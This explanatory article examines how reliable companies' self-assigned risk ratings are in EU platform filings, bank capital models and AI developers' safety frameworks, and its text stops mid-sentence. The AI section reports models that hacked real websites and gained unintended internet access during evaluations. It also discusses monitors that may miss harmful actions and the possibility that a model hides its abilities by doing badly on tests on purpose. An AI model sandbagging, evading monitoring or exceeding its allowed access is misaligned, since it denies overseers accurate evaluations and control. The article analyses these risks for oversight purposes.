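# How reliable are the risk ratings that companies give themselves in regulatory filings?

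## What these ratings are and what "reliable" means

A self-assigned risk rating is a risk category, or tier, such as low, medium or high, that a company gives its own product, service or asset in a document that a regulator requires or relies on. Regulators let companies do the rating because they usually hold most of the data and expertise, though they also benefit from a low rating. The practice is central to the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines; the capital rules for banks; and the recent rules for developers of "frontier" AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

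The social network X provides an ordinary example of a rating under the DSA. In its August 2025 risk assessment, X (2025) rated the inherent risk of gender-based violence on its service, including sexual harassment, sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, as high. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are taken into account. X rated the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are taken into account, as medium. That made the subject a Tier 2 priority, below critical and high risks and above low ones. X uses these tiers to decide where to work on further safeguards first. A medium rating does not automatically lead to any payment or particular safeguard. X added that the results "should not be used for other regulatory or litigation purposes".

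The rating a bank gives a loan affects how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a manufacturer and places the loan in a grade with a probability of default (PD) of 0.5%, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. The usual formula for risk weights comes from the Basel Committee, the international group of central banks and supervisors that drafts capital standards. If the bank would lose 45% of the money in a default and the loan has two and a half years to run, the formula gives a risk weight of about 70%. The loan then adds about €7 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), the total of its assets after each is multiplied by its risk weight. At the basic minimum of 8%, the bank must hold about €560,000 of capital against the loan. If the bank had chosen a grade with a PD of 1%, it would have to hold about €740,000.

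AI developers rate risks that are much harder to measure. In a 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The higher rating invited scrutiny and called for an explanation, but Anthropic still went on to deploy Claude Fable 5.1 with the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low".

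A bank's grade is an input to a formula, so a grade that understates risk directly leaves the bank with too little capital. Ratings such as "medium" and "very low" are conclusions of an argument, and their effect depends on who reads the argument and what that reader can do about it.

### Who must file what

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

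Article 34 of the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires each of these companies to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and again before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being, including gender-based violence. Companies must consider severity and probability, but the article prescribes no scale, so companies set their own tiers. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the company's expense, in which the auditor gives an opinion on each obligation.

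According to the European Commission, Article 42 requires a company to send it the risk assessment, the account of its safeguards and the audit report as soon as each is complete. The company sends the same documents to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where it is established. If the auditor made recommendations, the company adds a report on what it did about them. According to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, the company must publish the documents within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential material from the public version.

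In the first round, 19 of 25 designated services published reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, and most of their assessments were already more than a year old (Albert 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*). TikTok and X blacked out passages in theirs. The Commission had presumed that a risk assessment was confidential, which the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, provisionally called maladministration. The public version of X's 2025 report still omits the counts of suspended accounts and removed posts on which several of its probability ratings rest. Only some of the 2026 reports were out when Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed them on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

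Banks need permission to use their own ratings when calculating how much capital they must hold. Otherwise, they use a standard table of risk weights. A bank that wants to use an internal model, its own statistical model for estimating risk, must apply to its supervisor, which for the largest banks in the euro area is the European Central Bank. EU law requires a rating scale with at least seven grades for borrowers who have not defaulted, and several years' experience with a comparable system before approval. The bank then reports regularly to the supervisor, which can demand changes or withdraw its permission. The bank's periodic disclosures give totals by probability of default (PD) band, but not the grades of individual loans.

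AI developers first made these filings voluntarily. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards that each one triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, which state a level of risk from current models and argue for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, begins with the risk that Anthropic's own models might sabotage the company's work.

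California has required safety frameworks by law since 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models that it uses only internally. The developer still chooses the thresholds and the rating scale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to check it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares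 with California's.

California's rules for outside checks on developers are unfinished. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reviews two further state laws and finds that neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-credentialed verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a registry for AI auditors that starts in 2029. On 18 November 2026, the state released recommendations that it write baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These were still proposals in early December.

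The EU regulates the same companies through its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model has the relevant capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). These duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model, with risk tiers that they define themselves. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

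The DSA and the AI Act can also overlap. For models embedded in a very large platform, *Recital 118* of the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk work under the DSA satisfies the matching AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A weak self-assessment under the DSA could therefore also count under the AI Act.

### Three properties

Ratings are reliable if they do not understate risk on average, if different raters put the same risk in the same category, and if risks in higher categories are greater than those in lower ones.

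A rating system can have any of these qualities without the others. A bank might assign PDs of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% to its three grades, while over many years 0.3%, 1.5% and 6% of the borrowers in those grades default each year. The grades rank borrowers correctly, but each understates the risk by a factor of three, so the bank holds too little capital. If a second bank gives every borrower a PD of 1% and 1% default, its ratings are correct on average but don't distinguish sound borrowers from weak ones. Two banks that use the same flawed model will agree on a shared borrower's grade and both be wrong.

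The most damaging kind of failure depends on what the rating is for. Capital requirements depend on the level of the rating, so supervisors worry most about ratings that are systematically too low. X uses its tiers to decide what to fix first, so ranking risks in the wrong order would misdirect effort even if the ratings were right on average. Comparing X's "medium" with TikTok's requires both companies to mean the same thing by it, and there is little reason to expect that they do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that platforms and auditors had largely taken their own approaches in the first published assessments and audits, and that few reported specific metrics.

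Ratings expressed in words are also coarse. Anthropic put Mythos Preview in the same tier as its predecessors but said it was riskier, so the rating doesn't show the difference. Ratings can also be misreported by accident. In the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June.

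Hacker and colleagues cite an argument by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and that neither regulators nor platforms have a principled method for choosing between them. If so, two raters who disagree about the risk to civic debate may both have done their job properly, which is an objection to requiring agreement at all. The objection is weak for bank loans, where default is a defined event that is eventually counted, but much stronger for platforms. Even there, it applies only to comparing ratings built on different definitions. Two people who apply one company's published criteria to the same evidence should still reach the same tier, but companies often don't publish their criteria.

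### Too low, or merely unsupported

An under-rating is a risk rating lower than the one that outcomes, direct tests or an independent assessor with adequate evidence would support, whether or not anyone intended it. A rating is unsupported if the evidence given for it does not establish it, though it may still be right. Critics of self-assessment often prove that a rating is unsupported and then write as though they had proved it too low.

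TikTok's 2025 assessment, which rated the residual risk to fundamental rights "Medium", is a clear example of a rating without published support. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society organisation, reviewed three years of reports from five platforms in *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). It found nothing in TikTok's report that would let a reader check the severity and likelihood behind that rating, or learn which rights were most affected. It also criticised X for explaining its risk tiers without disclosing the thresholds or criteria that separate them. Both criticisms look sound, but neither is evidence that the true category is "high". ECNL worked from the published reports, and the Commission may hold the missing evidence. The rating would then be supported, though the public could not check it.

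A rating can also be well supported and still be too low. A bank with ten calm years of data may justify a PD of 0.5% by every accepted method and then see 1.5% of its borrowers default each year over a full economic cycle.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", but that change alone doesn't show whether the earlier rating was too low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents may have revealed an existing risk, or newer models may have introduced a new one. To tell which, one would want a re-rating, in which an independent party assigns its own category to the same risk as of the earlier date.

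### What an outside check looks at

"Audit" and "review" can refer to different kinds of checks. One kind looks at the company's procedure, meaning whether it assessed every risk the law lists, consulted the people it should have and followed its own method. Another looks at whether the rating itself is right, such as whether a risk rated "medium" should be. A third looks at the underlying harm, by counting defaults, measuring how much illegal material users see, or testing what an AI model will do.

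X's rating for gender-based violence could be tested in three ways. An auditor could check that X had scored the probability, severity and controls and combined them as its method prescribes. A second assessor could use the same file to judge whether "medium" was justified, given that X acknowledged having no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity. A researcher could ignore the file, sample what users in the EU encounter, and measure how long non-consensual nude images stay up. X could pass the audit and fail the other two tests if it had correctly followed a bad method.

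Audits often examine only the procedure. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes the Article 37 audit as an external assessment of a platform's compliance, meant to support the Commission's supervision. Compliance could in principle include the harm itself, because Article 35 requires safeguards to be effective, and an auditor who took "effective" literally would have to measure whether they work. Audits have tended not to go that far. TikTok's first assessment cited its screen-time tool as a protection, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool works. Documents from US litigation indicate that TikTok's own staff expected little from such tools. Scott and Jahangir warn that the 2026 filings do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

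The regulators' own reading of the reports has the same limit. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published an overview of the risks that platforms had reported but did not re-rate them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board for identifying risks without assessing them, which makes platforms hard to compare, and for listing safeguards without judging whether they are effective. Similarly, SB 53 requires AI developers to follow the frameworks they have published, but the state could establish a breach of that duty without judging whether a "very low" rating was true.

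## How evidence becomes a category

### Platforms

In its first DSA assessment, X (2023) published the full calculation it uses to turn its judgements into a risk category. Staff score how likely a harm is to appear on the service, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (almost certain), and how severe it would be, also from 1 to 5. Severity combines scope (how grave the harm is), scale (how many people it reaches) and remediability (how reversible it is), and scope counts most. X then multiplies likelihood by severity. A result of 1 to 4 is negligible, 5 to 9 low, 10 to 14 medium, 15 to 19 high, and 20 to 25 critical. To allow for crises, X treats any harm of very high severity as at least a high risk, however unlikely it is.

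The result is the inherent risk, which X renumbers from 1 (negligible) to 5 (critical). X then grades its safeguards, which it calls controls, as optimised (1), managed (2), defined (3), ad hoc (4) or weak (5). It multiplies the two numbers and applies the same cut-offs to the product to get the residual risk. In its later reports, X puts critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low and negligible ones in Tier 3.

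In 2025, X rated its risk of gender-based violence as medium. It judged the harm "likely" (4) and its severity high (4). The product is 16, a high inherent risk, which counts as 4 in the next step. X graded its controls "defined" (3), and multiplying 4 by 3 gives a residual score of 12, a medium risk in Tier 2. X wrote that many of these controls could count as "managed" (2), but that it kept the grade at "defined" because it has no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity. A "managed" grade would have lowered the score to 8, a low risk in Tier 3, even if the number of such images on the service had stayed the same.

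The ratings of several of X's most serious risks depend just as much on that one grade. The scores below apply the 2023 numbers to the words X used in 2025.

| Risk | Inherent risk | Controls | Residual score | Tier | Tier with the neighbouring grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical (5) | Defined (3) | 15, high | 1 | 2 if "managed" |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical (5) | Managed (2) | 10, medium | 2 | 1 if "defined" |
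| Child sexual abuse material | High (4) | Managed (2) | 8, low | 3 | 2 if "defined" |
| Gender-based violence | High (4) | Defined (3) | 12, medium | 2 | 3 if "managed" |

The grades "defined" and "managed" differ only slightly. In 2023, "defined" meant that safeguards were documented, formalised, repeatable and proactive, while "managed" meant that staff also managed them regularly and had a set process for acting on feedback. In 2025, X described its copyright safeguards in almost exactly the 2023 wording for "managed" but graded them "defined". Copyright stayed in Tier 3 under either grade, but the same looseness in any row of the table would change the tier.

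X's risk rating for child sexual abuse material also depended on a judgement about likelihood. X wrote that the probability ranged from "likely" to "almost certain" and rated the inherent risk high, which matches "likely". "Almost certain" would have given a score of 5 × 4 = 20, a critical inherent risk, which "managed" controls would have reduced to a medium risk in Tier 2. X instead placed the material in its lowest priority tier, alongside copyright infringement.

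Multiplying the grades also has some odd effects. "Ad hoc" controls leave every category unchanged. "Defined" controls lower a critical, high or medium risk by one category, and "managed" controls lower a critical or high one by two. "Weak" controls raise a medium inherent risk to a high residual one, which makes no sense if residual risk is what remains after safeguards are applied. The grades are ranks, but X multiplies them as if they were quantities, and nobody has measured whether "managed" controls let through half as much harm as "ad hoc" ones.

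The data behind the ratings are less reliable than the calculations. X estimated likelihood in 2025 by counting its own enforcement actions, meaning suspensions, removals and labels that restrict a post's reach. A platform that moderates less will record fewer actions, and could then rate the harm as less likely. X estimated scale from how many users reported each kind of content. It rated the scale of child sexual abuse material only "moderate" because users rarely report it, although people who seek out such material have no reason to report it. X acknowledged that user reports are an imperfect measure.

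Both counts also reflect the safeguards already in place, which inherent risk is supposed to exclude. Google conceded the general difficulty in its first assessment, calling the estimate of inherent risk "necessarily theoretical, imprecise, and abstract" because the company had long been working to reduce these risks. Bernard (2024) reviewed that assessment and four others in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*.

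X's ratings also depend on how it defines likelihood. In 2023 it reserved "almost certain" for events that occur daily. Non-consensual nudity presumably does occur daily on a service with over 94 million monthly users in the EU. Gender-based violence would then score 5 × 4 = 20, a critical inherent risk, and "defined" controls would leave it in Tier 1. By 2025 X was judging likelihood largely by each harm's share of all its enforcement, so a common harm could get a lower likelihood rating because other harms were more common.

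ECNL's complaint that X discloses no criteria for its tiers, which the previous section accepted, is therefore too strong. X printed its cut-offs in 2023, and the annexes to its 2024 and 2025 reports also contain matrices for likelihood, severity, controls and residual risk. But X blacked out enforcement counts and user-report figures, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether a harm should be rated "possible" or "likely".

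Readers can use the published matrix to test X's ratings for consistency. For eight of X's thirteen risk ratings in 2025, the 2023 numbers reproduce the published result in seven cases. The exception is the risk to elections and civic debate. X rated the inherent risk medium and its controls "defined", which should give a low residual risk in Tier 3, but it published a medium risk in Tier 2. Public health had the same two inputs and was rated low. No single matrix can produce both results, so either X used finer scores than it published, someone adjusted a result, or one of the two ratings is a mistake. If it was an adjustment, it made the elections rating more cautious.

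Changes of method make ratings hard to compare from year to year. In 2024, X redefined scope to give more weight to harm to vulnerable groups, and scale to mean how far content reaches users in the EU. Residual risk then fell in five areas, including hate speech and child sexual abuse material. X (2024) credited both better controls and "a more refined evaluation of the risks", but didn't say how much each contributed, so a reader can't tell how much safer the service became. X also merged the sale of illegal goods into consumer protection, where residual risk rose slightly.

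### How other platforms do it

The DSA doesn't set the list of risks to score, and platforms divide them very differently. In the first published round, Meta scored 122 risks before and after safeguards, grouped into eight areas and 19 "problem areas". Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, counted 22 problem areas in Meta's 2025 reports. Google scored 40 risks, 27 of them about fundamental rights. TikTok took its categories almost directly from the wording of Article 34 and subdivided only illegal content.

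How a company divides its risks into problem areas affects its ratings because it must combine many scores into a few ratings. Suppose a problem area contains six risks, five scoring 4 out of 25 and one scoring 20. Under X's cut-offs, the area would be low risk if rated by its average score of 6.7, but critical if rated by its highest score. With 122 scores to combine, Meta has a lot of discretion over which method to use.

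A risk that is missing from the list gets no rating. Nearly all of Meta's problem areas correspond to its own content rules, so its scores mostly measure how often users break those rules. Bernard found that excessive use, sleep disruption and social comparison were absent or barely mentioned. The design of the service can cause these harms even when nobody breaks a rule. Bernard thought this framing put a "thumb on the scale" towards the conclusion that Meta's safeguards were already working. Meta's defence would be that the Commission gave little direction, so Meta scored what it already knew how to measure. Bernard also noted that the Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical in wording, despite differences in their users, and that their ratings differed in only three of the 19 problem areas.

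TikTok did not rate inherent risk in its first assessment. It judged severity and probability with its safeguards already counted, which avoids the hypothetical estimate that troubled Google but doesn't show how much the safeguards lowered its ratings. TikTok described the severity of several risks as "material", a word that does not appear on its severity scale. Google published no table of results and described some risks with phrases such as "one of the higher" ratings. Google (2025) has since set out its method in six steps, and calls the stage between inherent risk and new safeguards an assessment of "preparedness".

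Of the judgements behind a rating, the credit for safeguards has the least published evidence. Chapman and Steinberg compared the safeguards that Meta and TikTok listed in their DSA assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. Screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls were often used by fewer than 2% of minors. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional break reminders. TikTok's managers had at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. The documents show that the companies had measured their safeguards, but Chapman and Steinberg found that such data was largely absent from the assessments. Most of the documents came out through plaintiffs' filings and concern American users, so they don't establish what a European residual rating should be.

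When platforms do give a number, it can measure the wrong thing. X reported that users appealed about 2% of its restricted-reach labels and that it overturned 1% of those appeals, and concluded that about 99% of the labels were correct. ECNL objected that this covers only one kind of label and leaves out how well X prevents illegal content. The 98% of labels that nobody appealed were also never checked, and the figure does not count posts that should have been labeled but were not.

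### Banks

Bank staff or software score a borrower on its accounts, payment record and prospects. This score determines the borrower's grade, though a credit officer may be able to override the score. The bank then gives each grade a probability of default (PD) based on how often similar borrowers have defaulted over the years.

The Basel Committee's formula works out how much a loan could lose in a very bad year. For loans to companies it is:

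K = LGD × [N(z) − PD] × m

z = [G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)] / √(1 − R)

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

m = [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b)

b = [0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD)]²

K is the capital required per euro lent. PD is written as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01. LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. M is the loan's remaining maturity in years. N(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below x, and G is its inverse, so G(0.01) is about −2.33. The natural logarithm is written ln, and its base, e, is about 2.718. R, the correlation, measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together with the economy. The Committee sets it between 0.12 and 0.24 and lowers it as the PD rises, on the view that weaker firms tend to fail for reasons specific to them. The term m adds capital for longer loans,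 and b controls how much it adds.

N(z) is the share of borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts the PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary expected losses with provisions, money already set aside. The risk weight is 12.5 × K, because 12.5 is the inverse of the 8% minimum. The table scales the €10 million loan from the previous section to a €10 billion portfolio with the same 45% LGD and 2.5-year maturity.

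| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Defaults in the very bad year, N(z) | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Maturity term, m | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital per euro, K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €9.23 billion | €6.96 billion |
| Minimum capital | €739 million | €557 million |

The risk weights match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the Basel Committee's illustrative table. Halving the PD cuts the capital by only about a quarter, or €182 million. The proportional cut is larger for safer borrowers. In the Committee's table, halving the PD from 0.1% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 29.65% to 19.65%, a cut of a third.

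A bank cannot alter the formula, but it has discretion over the inputs. One of its biggest choices is which years of data to base the PD on. Suppose that 0.5% of borrowers in a grade defaulted in each of ten calm years, and 3.5% in each of two recession years. The average over all twelve years is 1%. A bank that used only the calm years would get 0.5% and hold €182 million less capital on the same portfolio. EU rules require a long-run average that reflects good and bad years, but the bank still proposes which years are representative, how to adjust for a change in its lending, and how much margin to add for thin data. It also decides when a borrower who is still paying has become unlikely to repay in full, which counts as a default.

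Whether a bank estimates LGD itself depends on which version of the approach it has permission to use. Under the "foundation" version, the bank estimates only the PD and regulators set the LGD. For ordinary unsecured loans to non-financial companies in the EU, the LGD has been 40% since 2025, down from 45%, which lowers the two risk weights to about 82% and 62%. Under the "advanced" version, which banks can no longer use for the largest corporate borrowers, the bank estimates LGD as well. The capital requirement is proportional to LGD, so a bank that estimates 30% instead of 45% cuts its requirement by a third. Some studies have found that banks tend towards low estimates, and supervisors' inspections are the main check on them.

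### AI developers

OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, resembled the platforms' method. Staff rated each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and the company would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards. The revision of April 2025 dropped the two lower levels and applied the remaining two to models' capabilities. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

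OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. For self-improvement, a model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No test measures that effect directly, so someone must judge which test results meet the threshold.

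Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and for models that speed up AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company sets an "alert threshold" below a level to give warning before a model reaches it. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the level itself. The outcome is closer to a yes-or-no answer than to a rating on a scale, and the company uses its own judgement to decide whether a model that has passed the alert threshold has also reached the level.

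If a model fails simple tasks that any dangerous model could do, the developer can reasonably place it below the threshold. Passing those tests shows little, because the model may still be far from able to cause a catastrophe, so the developer turns to expert opinion and the judgment of its own staff. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. None of them thought so. They knew the work well, but 16 people is a small sample, and all of them worked for the company whose rating depended on the answer.

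Different measures of the same model can also support different conclusions, so whoever assigns the category has to decide which measure to trust. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, compares figures for an unreleased model called Model 2. On a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. According to the commentary, the index probably underestimates the model, because Anthropic may not have trained it for general skills.

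Anthropic doesn't use thresholds to set its overall levels of risk. Its August report defined misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report split this harm into three parts, based on whether it comes from misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in most situations, or unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The risk for each part is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards.

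This resembles the bank's formula, but its terms are expressed in words. Anthropic argued that harm from known misalignment was "low", that unknown misalignment across most situations was "very unlikely", and that its safeguards were "likely" or "somewhat likely" to stop catastrophic harm. From those claims it concluded that the risk was very low. It then chose to allow for uncertainty, which in this case raised the published rating to "low".

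The remaining risk depends heavily on the share of harm that slips past safeguards. With invented numbers, if a dangerous action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and monitoring stops 99% of such actions, the remaining risk is 1 in 100,000. If monitoring stops only 90%, the risk is ten times higher. The commentary disputes Anthropic's confidence on this point. Models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The episode is a reason to want a measured detection rate, though it doesn't disprove Anthropic's claim, because evaluation runs may get less scrutiny than the systems Anthropic relies on to catch sabotage.

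Anthropic argued that its models probably cannot pursue harmful goals covertly, citing tests in which they were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising their actions. It acknowledged that if its models could do so, many of its other claims would fail too. A model good at concealment could do badly on those tests deliberately, so they provide the weakest evidence about the models most able to pursue harmful goals covertly.

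Developers write their own thresholds and can change them. In the August report, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to models that could substitute for scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways a model might help. Anthropic might reply that a precise threshold is easier to apply than a vague one, and the commentary accepts that expertise is a reasonable main concern. The commentary also predicts that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find a way around it. X's 2024 redefinitions had a similar effect on its ratings. A bank, by contrast, needs its supervisor's approval for a material change to its model.

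### How far an outsider could recompute each rating

A bank's risk weight is the easiest to recompute. For each PD band, large banks publish the totals and the average PD, LGD and maturity. Anyone can put those averages into the formula and come close to the published risk weight. The banks also publish how many borrowers in each band later defaulted, which gives some check on the PD itself. Only the supervisor, which has access to the loan files and the model, can check whether a particular borrower belongs in its grade.

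An outsider can redo the final multiplications in X's ratings but can't reproduce the scores that go into them, and the grade for controls is a judgement that X describes in a paragraph. Access to internal files does not always solve this problem. Google's auditor, EY, found that Google had complied with the assessment duty in all material respects, but recommended that Google document its scoring well enough for an auditor to "support reperformance of risk rating". Bernard took this to mean that EY could not replicate the scores from Google's own records. Google promised better explanations for 2025. Scott and Jahangir describe a searchable library of the platforms' reports, which makes it easier to find what a company wrote about a risk but can't supply inputs that the company left out.

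An AI developer's rating doesn't come from a calculation that a reader can repeat. A reader can reject a step in the argument and form a different view of the conclusion, but has no rule for how much that should change the rating. The commentary on Anthropic's August report rejects the claims that the report's list of threats was sufficient and that safeguards would probably catch unknown misalignment, but still agrees that "low" was a better rating than "very low".

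## Ways to tell whether a rating is too low

Redoing a company's arithmetic can reveal calculation errors but not wrong inputs. To check whether a rating is too low, an outsider can compare it with what happened later or with other raters' views of the same risk, have a supervisor review the files, measure the harm directly, or ask experts to examine the company's argument. Any of these tests can wrongly flag a sound rating or miss one that is too low.

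### Comparing ratings with outcomes

This test works best for banks, because a large bank sees many defaults. Suppose a bank puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade with a PD of 1%. If the PD is right and borrowers default independently of one another, the grade will average 10 defaults a year, and chance alone will often produce 12 or 13. The checker therefore decides in advance how many defaults would suggest that the PD is too low. A common threshold is the lowest number that a correctly rated grade would reach less than 5% of the time. Here that number is 16, because a correctly rated grade would have 15 or more defaults in about 8% of years, but 16 or more in just under 5%.

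If the true default rate is 1.5%, the grade averages 15 defaults a year, one short of the threshold. It reaches 16 in only about 43% of years, so the test will usually miss the error. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the PD is high enough.

A recession hits many borrowers at once, so their defaults are not independent. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 borrowers whose business values have a slight correlation of 5%. A test designed to reject 5% of sound grades then rejected 16% of those with a PD of 0.5% and 27% of those with a PD of 5%. Raising the threshold avoids these false alarms but misses more of the ratings that really are too low. The table shows the effect for the 1% grade, using the same model of the economy as the capital formula.

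| True default rate | Chance of rejection if defaults are independent (threshold 16) | Chance of rejection at 5% correlation (threshold about 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (rating correct) | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 43% | about 15% |
| 2% | 84% | about 30% |

The threshold depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody knows exactly. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) calculated it for the same grade under a stricter test, which rejects only 1% of sound ratings. The threshold was 19 defaults if borrowers were independent, 35 at a correlation of 5%, and 77 at 20%, which is close to the correlation the capital formula assumes for such a grade. Adding borrowers barely helps when their defaults are correlated, because they all go through the same recession. With 10,000 borrowers, the threshold was 125 defaults if they were independent and 322 at a correlation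 of 5%.

More years of data would help more, but banks have few of them. The Committee also simulated five years of defaults among 1,000 borrowers whose true default rate each year was half a percentage point above the bank's estimate. One standard test missed the error 37% of the time when defaults were independent and 86% of the time when they clustered. The Committee concluded that statistical tests alone cannot validate a rating system.

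The same uncertainty affects results from real banks. Casellina and colleagues tested the grades that 45 EU banks gave to small and medium-sized companies between 2017 and 2024. A test that assumes defaults are independent flagged 16.7% of the money lent as under-rated. After allowing for defaults to cluster within years and for bad years to follow one another, they put the share at about 3%. The 3% figure assumes that default rates persist strongly from year to year. The banks' data suggested about half as much persistence, which would raise the share to 5.5% if the correlation between borrowers is 5%. Eight years of data are too few to show which figure is right.

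Very large grades have the opposite problem, because the test flags trivial errors. One grade in the study had 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54%, and 166 of the borrowers defaulted (1.75%). The grade failed the test, which added about €29 billion to the under-rated total, although it would have passed with a PD only 0.036 percentage points higher. A checker therefore needs to know the size of the error as well as whether the grade failed.

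Comparing a PD with a single year's defaults can also mislead, because a PD is meant to be a long-run average. A correct one will be below the default rate in a bad year and above it in a good one. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) reports that default rates on most loans to households and small businesses have risen since 2022, and that in some cases PDs have risen less. The banks may have become less cautious, or their long-run averages may not have caught up yet. Errors are also harder to see in calm years. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that large banks' trading losses exceeded the banks' own stated limits 0.09 times a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 times a quarter in 2007–2009. Accurate limits would have been exceeded 0.63 times a quarter.

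### Events that have never happened

Outcomes say almost nothing about ratings of rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a probability p each year, and years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

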